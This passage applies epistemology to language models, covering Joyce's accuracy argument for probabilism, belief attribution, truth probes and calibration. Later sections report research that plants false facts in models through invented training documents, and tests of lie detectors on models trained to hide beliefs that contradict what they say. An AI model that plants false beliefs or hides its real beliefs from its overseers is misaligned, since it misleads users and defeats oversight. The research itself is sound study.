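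Suppose something similar happens to model B, which subtracts a chemist's age at death from the year he died. A prankster adds three years to the age in every obituary of an obscure chemist before the text reaches B. B works the same way as before, but its score on obscure chemists drops from 60% to zero. Its method is now terrible if we judge it by reliability, but as good as ever if we judge it by how it handles the available records.

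Lehrer and Cohen allow for both judgments. They call a belief personally justified if it is probable given everything the person accepts in her effort to reach the truth, including what she accepts about her own reliability. It is verifically justified if it remains probable after we remove all the errors from what she accepts. The deceived thinker has the first kind of justification but lacks the second. A similar distinction would help B's developers, who should correct the obituaries rather than retrain the model not to subtract.

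Reliabilists can also count the deceived thinker's beliefs as justified if they measure reliability in Goldman's normal worlds, though Stich thought that choice of worlds arbitrary.

On Lehrer and Cohen's own theory, someone who can't assess how reliable her perception is has useful information but no knowledge, so Kornblith's plover, which keeps track of predators, probably does not know where they are. Critics objected that ordinary people do not assess their own reliability either. In reply, Lehrer and Cohen borrowed the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that one part of the mind produces perceptual beliefs automatically and another can evaluate them. They admitted that this was speculation about psychology, but thought it "impossible to avoid presuppositions about psychology when doing epistemology". Their case shows that justification may not require reliability, but it does not show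 that a theory of justification can ignore how minds work.

### A norm derived without psychology

The best example of a norm that does not depend on how minds work is probabilism, the view that credences should obey the laws of probability. These laws require credences in a claim and its denial to add up to 1. A historian who has a credence of 0.6 that a particular chemist was born in 1871 and 0.6 that he was not violates this requirement, because the two credences add up to 1.2.

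The traditional objection to her credences, the Dutch book argument, is that she would be certain to lose money if she bet according to them. She would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the chemist was born in 1871, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if he was not. She would spend $1.20 and get back only $1 either way. But this is a practical reason to change her credences, and it is not obvious why a practical reason should matter to someone who only wants to know about chemists.

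Joyce (1998) argued in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* that credences like the historian's also represent the world less accurately than they could. She has a credence of 0.6 that the chemist was born in 1871 and 0.6 that he was not. If he was, her squared errors add up to (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If he was not, the two errors swap and the total is the same. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, her total would be 0.50 in either case. She can therefore be sure, without knowing anything about the chemist, that those credences would be more accurate.

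Joyce's own example is a person with credences of 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to too little:

| Credence in the claim | Credence in its denial | Total squared error if the claim is true | Total squared error if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

In both cases the repair raises or lowers the two credences by the same amount until they add up to 1. To see why this always works, we can treat each pair of credences as a point (*p*, *q*), where *p* is the credence in the claim and *q* is the credence in its denial. The pairs that add up to 1 lie on the straight line through (1, 0), which gives the truth values if the claim is true, and (0, 1), which gives them if it is false. The total squared error is the squared distance to whichever of these two points is correct. The repair moves the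 pair to the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem its squared distance to each of the two points falls by the same amount, (*p* + *q* − 1)²/2, which is 0.02 in both examples.

A pair already on the line cannot be improved in this way. Moving from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3, for example, brings someone closer to one end but further from the other. Joyce proved that the result about violations also holds for larger sets of claims and for any measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions. The proof uses no premise about how anyone came to have her credences.

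### Where a value enters

The theorem shows only that some credences are less accurate than others. To conclude that nobody should have them, Joyce relies on what he calls the Norm of Gradational Accuracy, which requires a rational person to aim at credences that are as close to the truth as possible. The argument also needs a principle about choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* calls Naive Dominance. Under this principle, roughly, a state is irrational if some other state would be better however the world turns out.

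Joyce's result therefore depends on a goal, though not on psychology. Quine could have accepted it as engineering that aims at accuracy and uses geometry instead of psychology. Joyce would deny that people may choose a different goal, but his proof does not rule that out.

The six conditions also bring in judgments about what counts as accuracy. It is hard to deny the condition that moving one credence closer to the truth, while the others stay the same, always improves accuracy. Another condition, Symmetry, is less obvious. It requires that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, a compromise that leans towards the first is exactly as inaccurate as one that leans equally far towards the second. Joyce thinks any other rule would be biased. But Symmetry rules out measuring inaccuracy by the plain size of the error. By that measure, credences of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total error of 1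 whatever the truth is, and so do 0.5 and 0.5, so the historian would gain nothing from the repair. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argues that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them.

Joyce says that accuracy is "only one virtue among many", and that we also want beliefs to be informative, simple and well justified. According to *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection*, the argument starts from the stronger claim that accuracy is the only fundamental source of a credence's epistemic value. The same paper finds a gap in the argument if people have outright beliefs as well as credences. Suppose the historian believes outright anything to which she gives a credence above 0.55. If she gives 0.6 to both the claim and its denial, she believes both, so she is certain to have one true belief and one false one. If she gives 0.5 to each,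 she believes neither. If she values a true belief much more than she minds a false one, she might reasonably keep the credences of 0.6, even though they are less accurate.

Probabilism is also much weaker than Kelly's norm of following the evidence. A historian who is 99% sure that the chemist was born in 1871 and 1% sure that he was not obeys the laws of probability, even if every record says 1868. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* suggests that defenders of accuracy can respond with similar arguments for stronger principles, such as the Principal Principle, which requires credences to match known chances. If we know that a coin is fair, for example, our credence in heads should be 0.5. These stronger principles may recover much of what Kelly wants, but each new argument needs its own assumptions about which errors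 count and how to choose under uncertainty.

### Norms that rest on facts

Even if norms do not come from psychology, whether a particular belief meets them depends on facts. Kim explains why justification depends on natural facts by comparing a justified belief to a good car. A car has to be good because of some feature that we can describe without calling it good, such as being reliable or comfortable. In the same way, a belief must be justified because of some feature such as being impossible to doubt or being caused by perception in the right way. If we could explain each evaluative word only by another, we would never reach anything that we could check.

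Kim applies a distinction from ethics to justification. G. E. Moore denied that anyone could define goodness in natural terms, but held that whatever is good is good because of its natural properties. Similarly, Kim thinks the standards for calling a belief justified must be factual, but that calling it justified is still an evaluation, and no list of facts means the same as "justified."

Scientists are good at finding facts, but Kim's requirement does not by itself let them decide which answers are justified. After the prankster has altered the obituaries, researchers could judge model B's answers by either of two standards. One says that an answer is justified if the method that produced it is right at least half the time, and the other says that it is justified if it follows from the available records. Both standards are factual, so both satisfy Kim's requirement. Researchers can establish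 that B's answers fail the first and pass the second. Kim's claim implies that some standard of this general kind is correct, but it does not identify which one.

Even applying Joyce's norm therefore requires some psychology, because someone has to find out what the historian's credences are. If psychologists found that most people's credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1.2, they would have learned that most people violate the norm. This would not count against the norm itself unless people turned out to be unable to follow it.

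### Applying the norms to a trained network

A language model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, but its stated confidence in a claim and in the claim's denial may not. A model might say in one conversation that it is 60% sure the chemist was born in 1871, and in another that it is 60% sure he was born in some other year. Software could ask the model about both claims and lower each figure to 50%, which would reduce the total squared error whatever the chemist's birth year was. This would work even if the developer didn't know how the network works and the network had no desires.

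A network may be unable to obey all the laws of probability. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no claims can be true or false in 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and people ask a model about far more than 30 things. If a network can't make its credences fully consistent, we might doubt that a norm of consistency applies to it.

Joyce's argument is still useful here because accuracy comes in degrees. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to the chemist's being born in 1871, 0.3 to his not being born then, and 0.4 to his being born in the 1870s. If software raises the first two figures to 0.5, it creates a new violation, since the chemist cannot be more likely to have been born in 1871 than in the 1870s. But the total squared error still falls by 0.08, whatever the truth is, so the repair is worth making. Other changes produce consistency without guaranteeing a gain in accuracy. If a model gives 0.6 to a claim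 and 0.6 to its negation, lowering only the first figure to 0.4 makes the two consistent, but raises the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.72 if the claim is true. A developer who can obey the norm only in part should therefore judge each change by its effect on accuracy, not by how many violations remain.

We can also doubt that the norm applies to a network, because the network never chose to aim at accuracy. Kelly would say that people do not choose this aim either, and that evidence gives them reasons anyway. But a thermometer did not choose its aims, and nobody thinks it has reasons. Whether the norm applies to a network depends on why it applies to anyone, and Joyce leaves this open. He lists three explanations philosophers have given for the similar norm that people should believe what is true, and says his argument works with any of them.

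Philosophers disagree about where the norm of seeking truth comes from, and the answer matters more for a network than for a person. Some think every believer has an intellectual duty to seek the truth, which would apply to a network if it has beliefs. Others, such as Richard Foley, think the norm comes from our practice of calling people justified or rational, which makes sense only for those who regard their beliefs as successful when true. A network with no view about what makes its beliefs successful would fall outside that practice, though we could still measure its errors. A third group thinks that aiming at truth is part of what makes a state a belief rather than a guess or a wish. If they are right, researchers can't first find a network's beliefs and then ask whether the norm applies to them.

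## Whether finding beliefs in a model already requires norms

If aiming at truth is part of what makes a state a belief, describing a network's beliefs requires a norm. Some philosophers go further and hold that a state counts as a belief only if it belongs to a set of states that are mostly true, fit together and guide what the thinker says and does. If they are right, a researcher who reports that a network believes a chemist was born in 1871 has already judged the network by standards of accuracy and good reasoning. Others think researchers can identify beliefs by the information they carry or by their causes and effects, and evaluate them later.

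### Interpreting a stranger

Suppose a visitor to a remote island hears a woman say the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. He guesses that it means "It's raining", which assumes that she notices the rain and is right about it. If she might be wrong about everything, the sentence could just as well mean "The sun is out", and she could be mistaken every time she says it. Donald Davidson concluded that an interpreter must start by assuming that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true. As Herrmann and Levinstein explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), this principle of charity applies to obvious matters, such as the weather or whether there are chairs in the room, and allows for many mistakes on subjects like monetary policy.

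Davidson also thought that what a belief is about depends partly on its links to other beliefs. Suppose someone says "The chemist was born in 1871" but thinks he may have died in 1850, denies that he was ever a baby, and doesn't think 1871 is a year. Any one of these could be a mistake, but together they make us doubt that the speaker has a belief about the chemist's birth at all.

Kim turned this argument against Quine. A psychologist who wants to know how stimulation leads to a theory has to find out which theory the person has arrived at, so she must attribute beliefs. Kim thought the psychologist has to ask whether each belief she is about to attribute would be reasonable given the others, and that a single general assumption that people are fairly rational would not be enough. For example, suppose a model answers that a chemist was born in 1871 and took his doctorate in 1875. A researcher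 could conclude that the model believes the chemist earned his doctorate at age four, that it has mixed up two people with the same name, or that one of the answers expresses no belief. If she rules out the first interpretation, she does so because anyone who believed the birth date would have good reason to reject the doctorate date.

Kim considered the objection that norms may help us find beliefs without being part of what beliefs are, much as a thermometer helps us find a fever. He replied that a scientist who studies belief still needs the norms to find out which beliefs people have. This is a good reply to anyone who wants psychology to replace epistemology, provided there is no other way to find beliefs. But it does not establish Kim's stronger claim that the concept of belief is itself normative.

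A follower of Quine could also stop talking about beliefs and study only states of the brain. Kim objected that if this follower picks out the relevant brain states by matching them with beliefs, she still has to attribute the beliefs, and if she ignores beliefs altogether, it is unclear what her work has to do with knowledge. With a network, ignoring beliefs is a real option, because researchers can calculate every output from the weights and the input. They could predict, without mentioning beliefs, that the imaginary model B will print "1868". But they could then say only that B had printed certain digits, not that it had got the chemist's birth year wrong.

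### Information and causal role

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. He argues that finding a network's concepts is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers identify the complete proposition, the network might believe it, aim at it or merely suppose it.

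Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a second system takes the facts about a network's computations, and about its surroundings if necessary, and lists the network's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers compares this with a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974, which was how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. Davidson had allowed his interpreter to use only behaviour. Researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about a network, whereas nobody knows all the physical facts about a person.

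They would still need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two kinds of principle that most such theories use. Under information principles, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions. For example, certain neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. Under use principles, what a state represents depends on what it causes. Neither kind seems to require that the thinker be rational. If a pattern of activations occurs when a text concerns someone born in 1871, and leads the network to print "1871", we seem to have found a representation without judging whether the network is rational.

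The difficulty comes when the state is wrong. Suppose the same pattern also occurs for a few people born in 1817. If a state represents whatever it correlates with, this one represents "born in 1871 or, occasionally, in 1817" and is never wrong. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a common solution, which relies on the idea that functions come from a history of selection. If training gave the pattern the function of representing 1871, its occurrence for someone born in 1817 is an error. This introduces only a modest standard of correctness, because it doesn't require the network's other states to be true or to fit together.

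Use principles also bring in a little rationality. Chalmers thinks it is plausibly part of what belief and desire are that a system tends to do what it believes will get it what it wants. A defender of the causal view can reply that this is just a pattern of causes and effects, and that pointing it out is not praise. That seems right, but a follower of Davidson could likewise reply that "most of these states are true, and few of them contradict each other" is a description. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether attributing a belief is a form of praise than about how accurate and coherent a system's states must be before it has any beliefs.

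### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein turn both sets of ideas into standards that researchers can apply. They think the usual ways of finding out what people believe work badly on language models. We can learn a person's credences by offering her bets or paying her according to her Brier score, but a model can't spend the money and may not want it. They therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false. The more fully such a state meets their four standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief.

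Accuracy requires that the beliefs researchers read from the model's state be mostly true on questions where they expect the model to know the answer. Accuracy is an epistemic norm for Joyce, but Herrmann and Levinstein use it as a test. They argue that beliefs are worth attributing only if they help explain why the model performs well, and that true beliefs explain this best. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity. A model that learned from doctored text, as B did from the prankster's obituaries, might have reasonable but false beliefs. They chose accuracy partly because it is easier to check. That is a sensible reason to choose a test, but what a thinker ought to believe can't depend on what researchers find easy to check.

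Choosing the questions still involves some evaluation. Researchers are supposed to use questions on which they are confident that the model "will or should" have true beliefs, given its training. To decide what a model should have learned from a body of text, they have to judge what that text is good evidence for.

Of the standards, coherence is most clearly also a norm. It requires the state to come close to obeying the laws of logic or probability, which Joyce defended as norms by the argument from accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein give that kind of argument for the standard, but they also give a reason that concerns measurement. If a method gives 0.9 for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and 0.3 for "The dog is to the left of the cup", we don't know what to record. Chalmers relies on the same idea when he discusses models' mistakes. He thinks that if a model gives the same wrong answer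 however we ask, this suggests a false belief, but if its answer changes with the wording, it may have no stable belief on the matter. Coherence also requires the method to work on combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". This requirement is purely a test, since a method's failure to handle "and" would be an odd reason to criticise the thinker.

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading beliefs from a model's internal state work for every subject, from cities to numbers. It is not a norm of belief, because a person's beliefs about plants are no worse if her brain stores them differently from her beliefs about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call the standard pragmatic and expect how models satisfy it to change as researchers' methods improve.

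Use requires that the model tend to rely on the state, in a role appropriate for belief, when producing its output. For example, if a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain, researchers might push its state for "Umbrellas keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the state. This is mainly a causal test, but someone has to decide that an umbrella is the better recommendation. The standard doesn't require honesty, because a model trying to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs.

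### What truth probes detect

Researchers have looked for such states mainly with truth probes, which are classifiers trained to distinguish a model's activations for true sentences from those for false ones. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as true if the total is high enough.

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in this way in 2023, using only accuracy as a guide. Burns and colleagues had searched without labels for a coherent probe, one that gave opposite readings for a sentence and its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their shorter account, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, gives the model as LLaMA 30b. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations like "Paris is not the capital of France". When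 Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. It fell even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network computes just two numbers for each sentence, one for how often its main words occur together and one for whether it contains "not":

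| Sentence | Words occur together | Contains "not" | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Paris is the capital of Peru | 1 | 0 | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | 5 | 1 | No |
| Paris is not the capital of Peru | 1 | 1 | Yes |

A probe trained on the first two sentences could learn to call a sentence true whenever the first number is above 3. It would then get both negated sentences wrong and score 50% overall. More training wouldn't help if the probe can only use a weighted sum of these two numbers, because no such sum separates the true sentences from the false ones. A better probe is possible only if the network also computes something that correlates with truth in both kinds of sentence.

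Later work suggests that some networks do. *Truth is Universal* presents a classifier designed to avoid the negation failure, which separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. This removes the worst counterexample, but not Levinstein and Herrmann's more general objection. Researchers can train and test probes only on sentences whose truth is settled, and on those sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that tracks one of these other properties can also pass a test of coherence, since most Westerners who believe a claim also reject its denial.

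Interventions can help test whether a model uses what appears to be a representation of truth. In a study that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and altered the activations that seemed to encode truth. If the model's answers get systematically worse after such a change, it was probably using those activations. But they also found that the direction marking truth could differ between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which counts against uniformity.

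The evidence is clearer for a network that other researchers trained to play the game Othello. Chalmers reports that their probe could read from its activations which squares held black and white tiles. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The researchers knew the true state of the board and, from the rules of Othello, which moves would suit it. Nobody has comparable rules for everything a language model might do with the belief that Paris is in France.

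The negation failure also illustrates Davidson's point. When a probe classifies both "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation as true, either the model believes a contradiction or the probe is measuring something other than belief. Researchers blamed the probe. They were surely right, since models answer ordinary questions about Paris well, but they used a standard of coherence to decide what counted as a measurement of belief.

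### Planting false beliefs

A test that looks for truths is poorly suited to finding false beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make a model believe claims they knew were false. They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to obvious errors such as "Gravity follows an inverse cube law", and usually gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct one at a time. They compared three methods: stating the fact persuasively in the prompt, editing the parts of the network associated with the fact, and training the network on 40,000 invented documents written as if the fact were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

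They then measured how deeply the model held each fact. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers set aside unclear answers.

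Both prompting and training on documents led the model to apply most of the false facts in tasks that didn't mention them. Editing the network mostly failed to do this. Under pressure, the prompted model often gave up its claims, but the model trained on documents kept all but the most absurd ones and often tried to persuade its opponent. When the researchers repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before it answers, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning had a negligible effect on six planted facts.

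The results of the internal tests were more mixed. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the planted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for the prompted model, even though that model dropped its claims when challenged. The prompted model's state may have been closer to what Chalmers calls supposition than to belief, and a probe that detects only whether a proposition is currently marked as true would not distinguish the two.

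Slocum and colleagues also tried a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 topics on which they had planted nothing, and trained the probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics before testing it on the one left out. The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe caught, because the probe may have detected some peculiarity of the invented documents instead. For instance, they contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

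The pattern across facts is roughly what Davidson would expect. The false law of gravity conflicts with much else the model has learned, and it was among the hardest to train into the model. The trained model used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That looks more like two separate habits than a firm belief. A more mundane explanation is that the original training text contained far more sentences contradicting the false law than sentences about the facts that took hold more easily.

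Work from 2026 suggests that it is still not easy to plant beliefs or to detect them. *Believe It or Not* had found prompting too weak, so *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents that matched facts stated in its prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the trained model still abandoned the facts in longer arguments, unlike models trained on documents about one particular fact.

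Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared four lie detectors, including two probes. He first tested them on 31 models, with between 2 billion and a trillion weights, that lied because a prompt told them to. All four detectors did better on the more capable models. He also tested them on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. On these, the probes and the detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would score 0.5. But Cooney had also used the written reasoning to verify what the 13 models believed, which favoured that judge. A researcher grading a belief detector needs some other way to tell what the model believes, and the grade depends partly on which way she chooses.

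### From carrying information to using it

Researchers have tested the "use" standard less than accuracy, because they know little about how a language model combines its states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a relevant recent paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares part of a model's activity to the thoughts that people can put into words and reason with, as opposed to the processing that keeps them upright. A blog summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), describes the paper's main tool, the Jacobian lens, which finds the concepts a model is ready to express by measuring the effect of the model's activations on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the representations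 of these concepts lie in a band of intermediate layers.

This is better evidence of use than an ordinary probe gives, because the lens picks out activations by their effects. But a model can be ready to express a concept without believing a particular proposition about it. It could be ready to print "1871" because it takes that to be the chemist's birth year, or because it is about to deny that he was born then. A model may also use some beliefs that it cannot easily report. If model B relies on a chemist's age at death to calculate his birth year but is not ready to mention the age, the lens might miss a state that plainly meets the "use" standard. The finding therefore supports the claim that some of a model's representations are available for use, but it does not show which of them, if any, the model uses as beliefs.

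### Recognising a belief and criticising it

Suppose a historian finds a priest's scrawl in a parish register and reads it as "1868". She can do this only because the marks are close enough to the standard shapes. It doesn't follow that the priest ought to have written perfect figures. Perhaps he should have written more neatly because other people would need to read the register, but the historian could read the date even if he had no such reason.

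The same is true of coherence. Suppose researchers count a pair of states as credences in a claim and its denial only if the two numbers add up to between 0.8 and 1.2. A model with 0.6 and 0.6 just qualifies. This rule for identifying credences gives no reason to move the numbers to 0.5 and 0.5. Joyce's argument does, but it needs the further premise that credences should be as accurate as possible.

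The standard for having a belief must be lower than the standard for having a good one. If credences in a claim and its negation had to add up to exactly 1 to count as credences, a model that assigned 0.6 to each would have no credences to criticise. Kim's argument allows for this because he claims only that every belief must be minimally rational. A minimal requirement for having beliefs also gives no one a reason to meet it. If a developer scrambled a model's states until none counted as beliefs, the product would be useless, but the model would not be violating a norm of belief.

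The two kinds of standard sometimes conflict. Slocum and colleagues count a belief as deeper if it survives counterarguments, which is reasonable if we want to know whether the model holds it. But a good thinker who is wrong about cakes should change her mind when someone gives her good reasons. The researchers also found that it made little difference whether the planted documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. A model can therefore pass demanding tests for belief even if the source of a claim has little effect on whether the model comes to believe it.

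Kim was probably right that we can't find out what a system believes without some standard of good reasoning. But that standard only lets us say that a model has a credence of 0.9 that the chemist was born in 1871. To say that the credence should have been 0.6, we also need a standard for degrees of confidence and a reason to hold the model to it.

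## Calibration as a norm, and what must be chosen before it can be applied

A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true, and the same holds for every other level of confidence. A single credence is hard to fault on its own. If a model is 90% sure that a chemist was born in 1871, and he was, even 90% was too low. When we say the model should have been 60% sure, we usually mean that it is right only about 60% of the time when it claims 90%. Researchers can check calibration with a list of the model's claims, its confidence in each, and which were true. To say which of two models is better, they also have to decide which claims to count, which score to use and how bad a wrong answer is.

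### Measuring calibration

Researchers often sort a model's answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%. In each bin, they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and 40 with 55%. If 48 of the first group (80%) and 22 of the second (55%) are correct, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

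A model's measured calibration depends on which questions it is asked. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to every answer about a chemist, and its answers are correct for 90% of famous chemists and 50% of obscure ones. Its calibration error is zero on a test with equal numbers of each, but 0.2 for a genealogist who asks only about obscure chemists.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, mention a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. Like the model that always reports 20% confidence, this forecaster is calibrated but nearly useless. Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are true and a first forecaster gives all 100 a probability of 0.3. Her squared error is 0.49 on each true claim and 0.09 on each false one, so her Brier score, the average squared error, is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A second forecaster gives 0.9 to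 30 claims, of which 27 are true, and 3/70 to the other 70, of which 3 are true. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is about 0.056. A third forecaster sorts the claims in the same way but gives 1 to the 30 and 0 to the 70. She is certain but wrong about six claims, so her score is 0.06.

| Credences | Calibration error | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
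| 0.3 for every claim | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 for 30 claims, 3/70 for 70 | 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| 1 for 30 claims, 0 for 70 | 0.06 | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.056 |

The last two columns split the Brier score into two parts. The first is the squared difference between each credence and the share of claims given that credence that are true, averaged over all claims. For the third forecaster this is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × (3/70)², or about 0.004. The second is the score she would have had if she had stated those shares as her credences. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) calls this second part refinement and shows that every proper scoring rule splits in the same way.

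The remainder is small when a forecaster is good at telling true claims from false ones, which is called discrimination. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives a simple way to interpret discrimination when forecasts are calibrated. The second forecaster's average credence is 81% for true claims and 8% for false ones. The difference is 0.73, which matches the improvement in his Brier score: it is 73% lower than the first forecaster's 0.21.

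The first forecaster ties with the second and beats the third if we judge them only by calibration error, even though she has told us nothing about any particular claim. Calibration alone is therefore a poor norm.

### Scores that favour honest forecasts

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects the best score from reporting her actual credence. If her credence is *p* and she reports *q*, she expects a score of

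*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *q* = *p*. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper rules encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest.

Many natural measures fail this test. If we score forecasts by the plain size of the error, someone with a credence of 0.7 expects an error of 0.42 if she reports 0.7 but only 0.3 if she reports 1. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives a stranger case. An urn contains a red, a green and a blue ball, and someone will draw one at random. A person who gives each colour a credence of 1/3 has a total error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. Her total error would fall to 1 if she gave each colour a credence of 0, even though she would then be certain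 that no ball will be drawn.

The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the credence given to whatever turned out to be true, is also proper. Pretraining uses this score for next-token predictions, which explains much of why pretrained models tend to be calibrated.

### Calibrated about text

Pretraining rewards a network for matching the actual frequency of an ending. If "blind" ends 70% of the sentences about bats, a network that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average error of −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.76, while a network that gives it 0.7 has an average error of about 0.61.

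Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare how often the model would produce such texts with how often they really occur. If the two differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the average error. If the model can be adjusted this way and has not been, its training error is not yet at a minimum. This result does not guarantee low calibration error, because it concerns a single dividing line between more and less probable texts.

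It is also a result about text, so the network that gives "blind" a probability of 0.7 is calibrated about what people write but wrong about bats. Kalai and Vempala point out that even calibration about words means little for the information the words convey. For example, old trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated about words but mostly produce gibberish.

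Pretrained models can still be well calibrated on questions about the world. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues gave a model with 52 billion parameters a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was true. When the model gave "true" a certain probability, about that share of the answers were true. This is probably because the next token in exam-like text is usually the right answer, so a model that predicts the text well also predicts the truth well. We can't assume this where writers are often wrong.

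### When good prediction leads to false statements

Kalai and Vempala proved that, for some kinds of facts, a model calibrated about text has to produce falsehoods. Their facts are arbitrary ones, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no one could work out from other facts. They assume that the training text contains no errors and at most one such fact per document. A model is calibrated in their sense if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability make up about the same share of natural text as of its own output. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, their simplest result is

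false statements ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*.

Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. *C* measures miscalibration, *F* is the number of true facts, and *H* is the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind. Suppose that each of a million documents reports a lunch, that 20% of them report a lunch no other document mentions, and that possible false lunch reports outnumber true ones by billions to one. The last two terms then come to about 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in at least 19% of its statements about lunch. A model that was wrong in only 5% would have a miscalibration of at least 0.14.

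The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of facts seen exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next document will report something new. If a fifth of new documents would report unfamiliar lunches, a calibrated model has to produce unfamiliar lunches about a fifth of the time. But it cannot tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the ones it produces are false. A model could avoid this by repeating only lunches from its training text, but it would then underestimate how often people write something new.

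Laudan was interested in conflicts between goals like this one. For arbitrary facts, a model cannot be the best predictor of text and also never make things up, and the theorem does not determine which goal a developer should give up.

The paper's title sounds stronger than its result. Kalai and Vempala note that false statements are not inevitable, since developers can reduce them in post-training, though this makes the model less well calibrated. The proof also gives no reason to expect mistakes in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training text. Kalai and colleagues extend the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know", but they add that a system that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

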